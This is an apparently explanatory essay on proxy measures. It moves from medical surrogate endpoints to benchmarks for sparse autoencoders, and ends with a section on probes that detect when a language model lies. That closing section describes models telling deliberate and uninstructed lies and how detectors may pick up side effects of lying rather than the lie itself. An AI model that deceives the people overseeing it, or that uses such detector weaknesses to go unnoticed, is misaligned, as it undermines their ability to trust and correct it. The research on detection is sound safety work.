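While CAST was running, the statistician Ross Prentice worked out what a surrogate would have to do to replace the clinical outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that a test for "no effect of the treatment on the surrogate" also be a valid test for "no effect on the outcome". To make this checkable, he stated two conditions. The surrogate must help predict the outcome, and once one knows a patient's surrogate history, knowing the treatment must add nothing. If λ is the rate at which the outcome occurs at time t, S the surrogate's history and x the treatment, the second condition is

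λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

In CAST, this would have meant that patients with the same history of extra beats had the same risk of death whether they took encainide or placebo. The condition fails if the drug causes harm in any way other than through the extra beats.

Under this definition, a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol.

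Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, set out the criteria as four tests on a single trial and explain why they are hard to use. The treatment must significantly affect both the surrogate and the outcome, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and the surrogate must capture the treatment's full effect on the outcome. Researchers usually treat the last test as passed if the treatment's effect on the outcome is no longer significant after adjusting for the surrogate. But a non-significant result does not prove that no effect remains, and small trials easily produce such results. A surrogate also fails the criteria in any trial where the treatment has no effect on the outcome, even if the surrogate correctly shows no effect.

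Other statisticians proposed replacing the pass-or-fail test with a scale, the proportion explained. It equals (β − β_S)/β, where β is the treatment's effect on the outcome and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. Despite its name, it can fall below 0 or above 1. Suppose a drug adds one unit to both the surrogate and the outcome, and each patient's random deviation in the outcome is exactly twice the deviation in the surrogate. The outcome can then be calculated exactly from the treatment and the surrogate, yet the proportion explained is 200%. Molenberghs and colleagues use a case like this to argue that no single trial can settle whether a surrogate is valid.

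### Association across patients and across trials

Their alternative uses many trials and produces two measures. Individual-level R² is the squared correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients, after adjustment for treatment and trial. Trial-level R² is the share of the variation between trials in treatment effects on the outcome that is explained by the effects on the surrogate and the surrogate's average level in each trial. Someone choosing between treatments needs a high trial-level R².

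A high individual-level R² does not guarantee that a drug that improves a marker will also improve survival. Suppose survival in months is 10 times the marker for untreated patients, and 10 times the marker minus 15 for treated patients. The marker predicts survival perfectly within each group, so the individual-level R² is 1. If the drug raises the marker by one unit on average, it adds 10 months of survival through the marker but removes 15 through other effects, so treated patients live 5 months less on average.

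In the early 1990s, AIDS researchers used the count of CD4 cells, white blood cells that the virus destroys, as a surrogate for progression to AIDS or death. Fleming and DeMets report that, across 16 major trials, the count improved significantly in 7 of the 8 in which treatment slowed progression or prevented deaths, and in 6 of the 8 in which it did neither. Treatment therefore worked in 7 of the 13 trials with a favourable CD4 result (54%), compared with 8 of all 16 (50%). In one large trial, Concorde, 1,749 people without symptoms took the drug zidovudine either at once or only after symptoms appeared. Immediate treatment slowed the loss of CD4 cells, but 95 people in that group died, compared with 76 in the other. These trials tested an early class of drugs, and a surrogate can perform differently with a later class.

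Estimating trial-level R² requires past trials of comparable treatments that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Molenberghs and colleagues suggest, for instance, trials that compare drugs from one class with the same standard treatment. The only trials of this kind available for the CAST pilot study were the earlier ones, which had discouraging results.

### How large an effect on the surrogate is enough

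In 2006 Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect to help regulators decide whether to trust a particular new result, which they cannot judge from trial-level R². *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes it as the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a meaningful effect on the outcome, or at least rules out harm.

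Suppose that in past trials, deaths were 2% lower on average for each unit by which a drug raised a marker, and drugs that left the marker unchanged had no effect on deaths on average. The effect on deaths varied between trials with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and trial-level R² was 0.8. The variation the marker doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.8), or about 4.5 points, so a 95% prediction interval extends 8.8 points either side of the best guess. For a new drug that raises the marker by 3 units, the best guess is 6% fewer deaths, but the interval runs from 15% fewer to 3% more. The whole interval shows a benefit only if twice the rise in the marker exceeds 8.8, so the threshold is 4.4 units.

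| Trial-level R² | Margin either side of the prediction | Threshold effect on the marker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.9 points | 6.9 units |
| 0.8 | 8.8 points | 4.4 units |
| 0.95 | 4.4 points | 2.2 units |

The true thresholds would be higher, because these figures don't include the sampling error in the past trials or in the new one. They also apply only if the new drug is similar to the old ones. A drug that harms patients in a way no earlier drug did could meet the threshold and still raise deaths.

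### The surrogate paradox

CAST is the standard example of the surrogate paradox. The drugs improved a marker associated with better survival, yet more patients died, apparently because the drugs directly caused harm that outweighed any benefit from improving the marker. The paradox can also occur when a drug affects the outcome only through the marker. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) attributes this second case to an unmeasured difference between patients.

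Suppose the marker has no effect on survival in 80% of patients, and each unit of it adds a year of life in the other 20%. A drug raises the marker by one unit in the first group and lowers it by two in the second. The marker rises by 0.4 units on average, which looks beneficial because a one-unit rise in everyone would add an average of 0.2 years of life. But the drug shortens lives in the second group by two years, so patients overall lose an average of 0.4 years. Without survival data, no average across all the patients would reveal this harm.

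Three conditions together rule out the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) states them with S as the surrogate, Y as the outcome, higher values better for both, and the superscripts 1 and 0 for treated and untreated patients:

- The chance of a good outcome rises with the surrogate in each group: P(Y > y | S = s) increases with s.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards: P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s) for every s.
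- At any given value of the surrogate, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones: P(Y¹ > y | S¹ = s) ≥ P(Y⁰ > y | S⁰ = s).

The drug in the example violates the second condition if all patients start with similar marker values, because it pushes a fifth of them to the bottom of the range. Encainide and flecainide probably violated the third. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a treatment can violate one without doing harm. Checking the first and third conditions requires outcome data, so researchers can check them only in an earlier trial and must then assume that the relation between surrogate and outcome is the same in the new one.

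Hsiao and colleagues replace that assumption with a stress test. They take the relation between surrogate and outcome from the earlier trial, generate many altered versions within a set distance of it, and apply each version to the surrogate values measured in the new trial. The new result is fragile if slight alterations often imply harm, while the paradox is unlikely if only drastic ones do. The method needs just one earlier trial, but someone still has to judge how different the new treatment might be, which can't be determined by statistics alone.

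### Surrogates that held up, and the case for using them

Blood pressure proved a more reliable proxy than extra heartbeats, at least for one type of drug. A large American trial treated patients with mildly high blood pressure in steps, starting with diuretics, which make the body shed salt and water. Total deaths fell by 17%. A later trial of low-dose diuretics in older people also found better survival, with fewer strokes and non-fatal heart attacks. In 1996, Fleming and DeMets accepted blood pressure as a reliable surrogate in trials of low-dose diuretics, but not of newer types of blood pressure drugs, for which no completed trial had yet measured deaths or heart attacks in comparable patients.

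Cholesterol was a better proxy for deaths with simvastatin than it had been in the 50 earlier trials. The drug lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30% in Scandinavian patients with heart disease. Hsiao and colleagues describe two more recent cases. The FDA approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and two years later further results showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared plaque from the brain, but they report that patients fared no better, and the manufacturer withdrew it. The Jardiance result does not prove that lower glucose prevented the deaths, but patients got a useful drug two years before anyone could have shown that it saved lives.

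Such gains in time are the main argument for surrogates. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming acknowledge that trials need substantial resources to measure outcomes patients can feel, which gives researchers a strong incentive to find designs with fewer patients, shorter follow-up and lower costs. A trial of finasteride to prevent prostate cancer might have needed more than 50,000 men to detect an effect on symptoms or deaths. Using biopsy results instead cut that number by a factor of three. Surrogates can also spare patients a procedure. For example, a blood test can replace a liver biopsy in children with fatty liver disease.

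Fleming and DeMets would use surrogates to decide which treatments to test in a large trial, and clinical outcomes to decide which treatments patients should get. Even the screening step can go wrong. In children with a rare immune disorder, interferon gamma cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the two laboratory measures that researchers expected it to improve. The investigators originally planned a placebo-controlled period so short that only those measures could have shown a difference. If they had not lengthened the trial, they would probably have discarded an effective drug.

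The size of the trial needed to check a surrogate depends on how wrong the surrogate is. CAST detected the harm from encainide and flecainide with about 1,500 patients and ten months of follow-up because the harm was so large. A drug that prevented a few deaths in every thousand patients would have required a far bigger trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning against flecainide for patients like those in CAST but argues that doctors have extended it, without direct evidence, to people with quite different heart conditions.

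## Sparse autoencoders: better scores without better results in use

Medical researchers can check a surrogate by running a larger trial and counting deaths, but nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses against which to check a method for finding them. From 2023, many researchers tried to extract these concepts with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and judged new designs largely by how accurately they reproduced the model's activations. When several groups later tested SAEs on practical tasks, simpler methods usually did as well or better.

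### How a sparse autoencoder works

In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the activation for a word at any one layer is a list with 2,304 entries. A single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts, so reading the entries one by one reveals little. SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents many more concepts than the list has entries. Each concept, or feature, has its own direction in the space of activations, and only a few features are active at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write an activation x as

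x = Σ aⱼfⱼ

where the fⱼ are the feature directions and nearly all the coefficients aⱼ are zero.

An SAE tries to recover this sum from activations alone, without any labels. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. Researchers call these entries latents. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction for each active latent, in proportion to how strongly that latent fires:

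- encoder: z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)
- decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The SAE learns the values of the W and b terms, and the function f sets weak latents to zero. In the original design, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, so minimising it favours using fewer of them. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs 73,728 latents for Gemma's 2,304 numbers and let about 160 be active at a time in their main comparison. To interpret a latent, a person or a second language model reads the texts that activate it most and writes a label, such as "mentions of living rooms".

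Neither half of this objective is informative alone, because an SAE that may use all its latents can copy the activation without separating any concepts, and one that uses none is perfectly sparse but useless. Researchers therefore compared SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, measured as L0, the average number of active latents. They reasoned that an SAE limited to a few latents per activation would reconstruct it poorly if their directions missed the real features. Reconstruction error also takes little compute to measure and needs no labels. A common version is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always predicting the average activation.

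Most of the new SAE designs that appeared between October 2023 and December 2024 changed how the SAE enforces sparsity. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, BatchTopK fixes only the average number per input across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs also require nested subsets of the latents to each reconstruct the activation on their own.

### Tests on practical tasks

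In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether all this work had produced something useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful intent in chatbot requests, because people care about it and can describe it without mentioning interpretability. A linear probe, which gives a weight to every number in the activation, can pick up accidental cues in its training examples. The team expected a probe restricted to a few SAE latents to rely on the important concepts instead, and therefore to do better on unfamiliar data.

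They trained probes on 4,046 requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Some of the harmful requests used jailbreaks, which are texts that trick a chatbot into complying. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as those that asked only how many words a dangerous request contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar test cases came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training data.

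Smith and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. The linear probe reached 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and passed a test on similar data, but they did worse on the unfamiliar data. Further training of the SAEs on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

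The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's copy of the activation instead of the original. The AUC fell by about 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The reconstruction error, the small part of the activation that the SAE failed to copy, therefore included information that mattered mostly on unfamiliar data.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison on 113 datasets, with tasks from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They imagined a practitioner who tries five standard methods on validation data and uses the best, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on held-out data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly, as can happen when a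 method wins on validation data partly by luck.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples and made one class as rare as 5%. The extra option did not raise the average in either case. In direct comparisons, logistic regression, a standard linear probe, did better on average than SAE probes, both when they flipped up to half the training labels and on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples. In one example of how an SAE probe can fail, a latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

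The choice of baseline made a large difference. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested such probes on 60 datasets. When the baselines read only the last word's activation, the probes beat them 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% for SAE probes that also read only the last word. The figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole text.

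Their most relevant result for a research programme comes from comparing eight SAE designs in order of publication. This is the closest equivalent here to the record of past trials that medical statisticians use to check a surrogate. Newer designs gave slightly better probes under ordinary conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the differences between designs. Eight designs are too few to rule out a modest gain.

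Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to treating these experiments as tests of SAEs. Marks argued that they tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which might be false even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts. Smith and colleagues had raised similar doubts themselves, suggesting that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, or that the SAE might capture accidental cues as faithfully as real ones. Kantamneni and colleagues also call probing performance a proxy, though they think it is a better one than reconstruction error.

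The DeepMind team cut back its basic research on SAEs, citing its own result and other groups' failures to remove knowledge from models or steer them with SAEs. The team later judged that its 2024 work had gone more slowly than it could have because it had measured progress by reconstruction and sparsity rather than by performance on tasks. It had found designs with lower error, but could not say what a lower but nonzero error implied about what an SAE could do.

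### Interpretability as a proxy for steering

Many researchers also scored SAEs on how easy their latents are to interpret. In the usual automated test, one language model describes a latent from examples, and a second uses the description to predict which other texts activate it. Smith and colleagues show how averaging these scores can mislead, using a hypothetical SAE in which most latents each detect one particular pair of words, while a small fraction fire constantly and do all the reconstruction. The average score would be high even though the latents that carry most of the information would be hard to describe. Smith and colleagues suggest weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

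Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. Steering means adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations while it writes, to push a concept such as cake into the answer. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. A judge model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and the steering score combined the three ratings.

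They measured agreement by Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with about 50 active latents, and disappeared among SAEs with 520 or more.

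Most latents steer badly, and average steering scores before any selection were only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2. Wang and colleagues then selected latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next word. This raised the averages to between 0.29 and 0.40, but the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08 (−0.06 to 0.22), indistinguishable from zero. Part of that fall may come from a mismatch, since the interpretability score still covered each whole SAE while the steering score now covered only a few selected latents. Still, anyone who wants an SAE for steering would learn more from measuring steering than from an interpretability score.

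### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE scores if it is unable to learn some of what it is supposed to learn. They trained three kinds of handicapped SAE as baselines. One had random decoder directions that never changed. Another had random encoder weights, so that chance largely determined which texts activate each latent. In the third, the decoder directions could move during training, but only while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

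The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs. In the probing columns, a classifier uses only the one or five latents that best separate two classes of text, and random guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity, such as a city, without altering others.

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
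|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The SAE whose decoder stayed close to its initial values also scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so a good score on the usual metrics doesn't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

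"Match" is too strong for some of these figures. The headline comparison for probing (0.69 against 0.72) uses the random decoder, while the one for editing (0.73 against 0.72) uses the decoder kept near its starting values. No single baseline did well on everything. Across two language models and all the baselines, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each figure is based on only three runs, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the baselines and the trained SAEs were equal.

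The best-performing baseline is also less random than it sounds, because its directions can still learn a good deal about a feature. In 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that must keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.691, but editing fell only to 0.681 and single-latent probing to 0.637.

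Probing and interpretability scores also depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. A random decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so the random encoder is the stricter test for those two metrics. It still scored 0.638 in single-latent probing, keeping more than half of the trained SAE's lead over guessing. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A probing score of 0.70 therefore means little without a random SAE's score for comparison.

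### Repeating the measurements

By 2025 researchers had collected the main metrics in a standard suite called SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of them:

- Sparse probing trains classifiers on a few latents, using five collections of texts.
- A later variant, sae-probes, does the same on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues and fits the classifiers more carefully.
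- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading cue, for example because all the doctors in its training data were men. It deletes the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the N latents that matter most for recognising one profession and measures whether recognition of that profession suffers more than recognition of others.
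- Autointerp is the automated interpretability test.
- RAVEL is the causal editing test.

Chanin first ran each metric five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a computation's random choices. Any variation in the scores was therefore noise. Chanin calculated that two SAEs, with one run each, must differ by about 3.9 times the standard deviation of these scores for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

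| | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

At TPP's usual setting, which deletes 10 latents, the average score was 0.025. The smallest reliable difference would be about 0.039, which is larger than the average score. Averaging five runs of each SAE would cut this threshold by more than half.

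### Scores during training

Next, Chanin tracked the scores during SAE training. In one set of four deliberately different SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, scores on sae-probes, autointerp and ordinary sparse probing improved for all four. SCR got worse for two of them at its usual setting, and TPP got worse for all four whenever it deleted 50 latents or more. Taken at face value, the SCR and TPP results mean that training damages SAEs. Nobody can check directly that longer training makes a better SAE of a real language model, but the improvement in most of the other metrics is evidence that it does.

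SCR had passed its negative controls. Chanin tested two broken SAEs on a real language model, one with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents and one with random weights. The intact SAE scored 0.208 on SCR, and both broken ones scored about zero. On sae-probes, the intact and shuffled SAEs both scored 0.881, because that metric never uses the decoder, and the random one scored 0.745. Anyone choosing a metric by these controls alone would have preferred SCR, yet sae-probes scores rose steadily during training, and sae-probes was the best of the six metrics at telling the four SAEs apart.

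The other set, which was closer to what researchers do in practice, contained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in the number of nested subsets drawn at each training step. Chanin trained each from three seeds to separate the effect of the design from chance. Of 34 scores, counting each setting of a metric separately, only seven showed a clear difference between designs: four measures of reconstruction and related basic properties, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and one part of RAVEL. On nine scores, a different design came first for each seed. Random rankings of the four designs would produce this result about 38% of the time.

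Reconstruction error was the most repeatable metric. It ranked the four designs in the same order for every seed, with the single-subset design first. With five latents, sae-probes consistently ranked the two-subset design first instead. A team that judged its SAEs by reconstruction error would get a clear answer every time and would have no sign that another reliable metric gave a different one.

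### Why the metrics agree only on large differences

Chanin then compared the metrics with one another. The rank correlation between two metrics averaged 0.44 across the four very different SAEs and 0.08 across the four similar ones. Rankings could differ even within a single metric, as those from ordinary sparse probing with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4.

Range restriction alone could produce a drop of this size, even if none of the metrics got worse. Suppose each score combines a quality that all the metrics detect with noise and other variation specific to that metric, and that the shared quality accounts for 44% of the variance across the very different SAEs. Any two metrics would then have a correlation of 0.44. If the standard deviation of quality is only a third as large among the similar SAEs, the shared variance falls to a ninth, from 0.44 to about 0.049, while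 the other 0.56 stays the same. The correlation becomes 0.049/0.609, or about 0.08.

This calculation treats rank correlations as ordinary ones, and both averages are rough because each set has only four SAEs. The similar SAEs also had much shorter training. But SAE research advances by comparing small changes to a setting, and the metrics barely agreed on those comparisons.

### Data with known features

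A metric can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, researchers generate artificial activations from features they have chosen, train SAEs on those activations, and see which of the features the SAEs recover.

Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic data from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave their SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71. Yet TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other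 three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

Chanin used a more elaborate artificial model with 16,384 features, many of them arranged in trees so that a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on it, across five designs and seven levels of sparsity, and measured how closely their decoder directions matched the true features. The table gives the rank correlation between this match and each metric. The sparse probing task was to detect single features that the SAE was large enough to learn.

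| | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 deleted) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 deleted) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

SCR has a respectable correlation of 0.65 at its usual setting, which deletes ten latents. But Chanin also built an oracle SAE, whose latents were the true features and fired exactly when they should, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One possible reason is that SCR always deletes the same number of latents. The oracle keeps each feature in a single latent, so most of the ten deletions remove something other than the misleading cue. An SAE that spreads the cue over many latents may gain from every deletion. This would also fit the negative correlations when SCR deletes hundreds of latents. Exposing this fault required an SAE better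 than any that researchers had yet trained. Ordinary controls could not have exposed it, because broken SAEs still scored lower than good ones.

Sparse probing had a milder problem. With 16 latents, the metric saturated. Almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Requiring the classifier to detect combinations of two or three features partly fixed this, raising the correlation at 16 latents from 0.49 to 0.87.

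Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP and finds sae-probes the most reliable of the six, probably because it uses so many datasets and fits its classifiers more carefully. Its tasks come from the test of practical use in which SAEs failed to beat simple methods, so that test has become a better proxy. Smith and colleagues had hoped for something like this, since a task at which SAEs fail gives later designs something to improve on. But the tests on artificial data covered only ordinary sparse probing, not sae-probes, and even sae-probes separated the similar SAEs poorly. It also doesn't use the decoder, so it can't measure whether an SAE is good for steering.

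Nobody can use artificial data to test Autointerp or RAVEL, because both need real language. Results also depend on details of the artificial model. At SCR's usual setting, its correlation with quality fell from 0.65 to −0.10 when Chanin made the features fire one and a half times as often, and rose to 0.90 when the features instead varied more in strength. Each variation used only five trained SAEs. In both, sparse probing also failed a negative control it had passed before, with correlations of about 0.7 on features the SAE was too small to include.

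A good result on artificial data may not carry over to real models either. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, TopK recovered far more features than its rivals, but on Gemma's activations the handicapped versions of TopK came about as close to the trained version as they did for other designs. More fundamentally, artificial activations are built as sums of separate features, while Smith and colleagues doubt whether real models contain a single true set of concepts. If they don't, recovering known features is a proxy for a target that doesn't exist in real models.

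### Discovery as a different use

Probing starts with a concept the researcher already has in mind. SAEs need no labels, so they can also turn up concepts nobody was looking for, and several researchers regard this as their best use. While preparing the harmful-intent data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before comparing the probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score by exposing a flaw in the data.

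Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent seemed to fire on bad grammar, but its activations often didn't match the labels. They had three language models classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority classification differed from the label in 25% of cases. Logistic regression also flagged the same kinds of error, so the discovery did not require an SAE. On the mislabelled sentences, though, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. SAEs also have a practical advantage here because public websites already describe many latents.

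SAEBench has no direct measure of this use. Apart from autointerp, which samples latents at random, the metrics in Chanin's audit all start with a concept someone has already labelled, so a design that was better at revealing surprises might score no higher than its rivals. In the exchange with Marks, a member of the DeepMind team wrote that most of the attractive applications of SAEs are in discovery and suggesting hypotheses. They were unsure whether this should be the field's central focus, but leaned towards yes.

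Marks puts only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability in such surprises. More of it, in Marks's view, lies in controlling what a model relies on when researchers have no data that isolates the unwanted part. In the method behind SCR, for example, a person reads the labels of the latents that a classifier uses and deletes the latents that concern gender, without needing examples labelled by gender. SCR replaces that person with an automatic rule, so SCR's failures in the audit don't show that the original method fails. But deleting gendered words from the text later did well on the same task. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than expected, and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones.

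## Lie detectors validated on lies the model was told to tell

The linear probes that SAEs mostly failed to beat can still pick up accidental cues in their training examples. This matters in lie detection, where a probe should reveal when a language model says something it believes to be false. Developers worry about lies that nobody asked for, but models seldom tell those when researchers want examples. Researchers have therefore mostly trained and tested probes on models prompted to lie.

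### Control tasks

The worry about probes predates their use in lie detection. In the 2010s, researchers used probes to study what language models had learned about grammar, for example by training a probe to sort words into 45 categories such as noun and verb. Such a probe can score well without using any grammatical information in the activations, because it may recognise each word and memorise its usual category.

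Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 categories, so "dog" might be labelled an adverb wherever it appeared, and trained the probe again on these labels. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to memorise the labels. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives the results for ELMo, a 2018 language model.

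| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with far fewer hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The neural network was slightly more accurate, but it could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also reverses the ranking of ELMo's first two layers. Linear probes were more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from making words easier to identify, rather than from representing grammar better.

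High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe succeeded by memorising words, but every other shortcut needs its own control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, controls for position. Its probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed it, by an average of 0.28 AUC on one model and 0.26 on another.

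Hewitt and Liang also assumed that the activations contain nothing that solves the control task, so only the probe can learn it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its method scored 74% on a control task. This made it look like the least selective probe, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

Selectivity also doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property, but a model can encode one thing and act on another. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) describes a finding by Galeone and colleagues that the direction in a model's activations that reveals whether it knows about a subject was at right angles to the direction that makes it refuse questions on that subject. Luikham found the opposite mismatch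 for deception. Just before the answer began, a probe could barely predict whether an uninstructed lie would follow, yet directions computed at that point were the most effective for making the model more or less deceptive. These results show that the best place to read a property may be the wrong place to control it, but they don't prove that a model ignores what a probe can read.

A lie detector can work by detecting a side effect of lying rather than its cause. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) notes that interrogators can exploit stress, which people often feel when they lie, though they can lie without it. A probe could rely on a similar side effect if that effect also accompanies lies unlike those in the training data.

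### How a deception probe works

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a widely tested design in 2025. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the AI Security Institute, describe the procedure:

- Pair simple factual statements with instructions to be either honest or deceptive.
- Cut the last five words off each statement, run the model on what is left, and record one layer's activations at the last five tokens (words or parts of words).
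- Train a classifier to tell activations under honest instructions from activations under deceptive ones.
- Score a new answer by averaging the classifier's output over all the answer's tokens.
- Set the threshold for an alarm so that 1% of ordinary chatbot answers exceed it.

The true-positive rate is the share of lies that a detector flags at its threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest answers it flags. AUC is the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer (0.5 for guessing). *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) prefers AUC because it does not depend on a threshold, but acknowledges that a detector in real use needs a strict limit on false positives. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, a detector that flags 96% of lies and 1% of honest answers raises about ten false alarms for every lie it catches.

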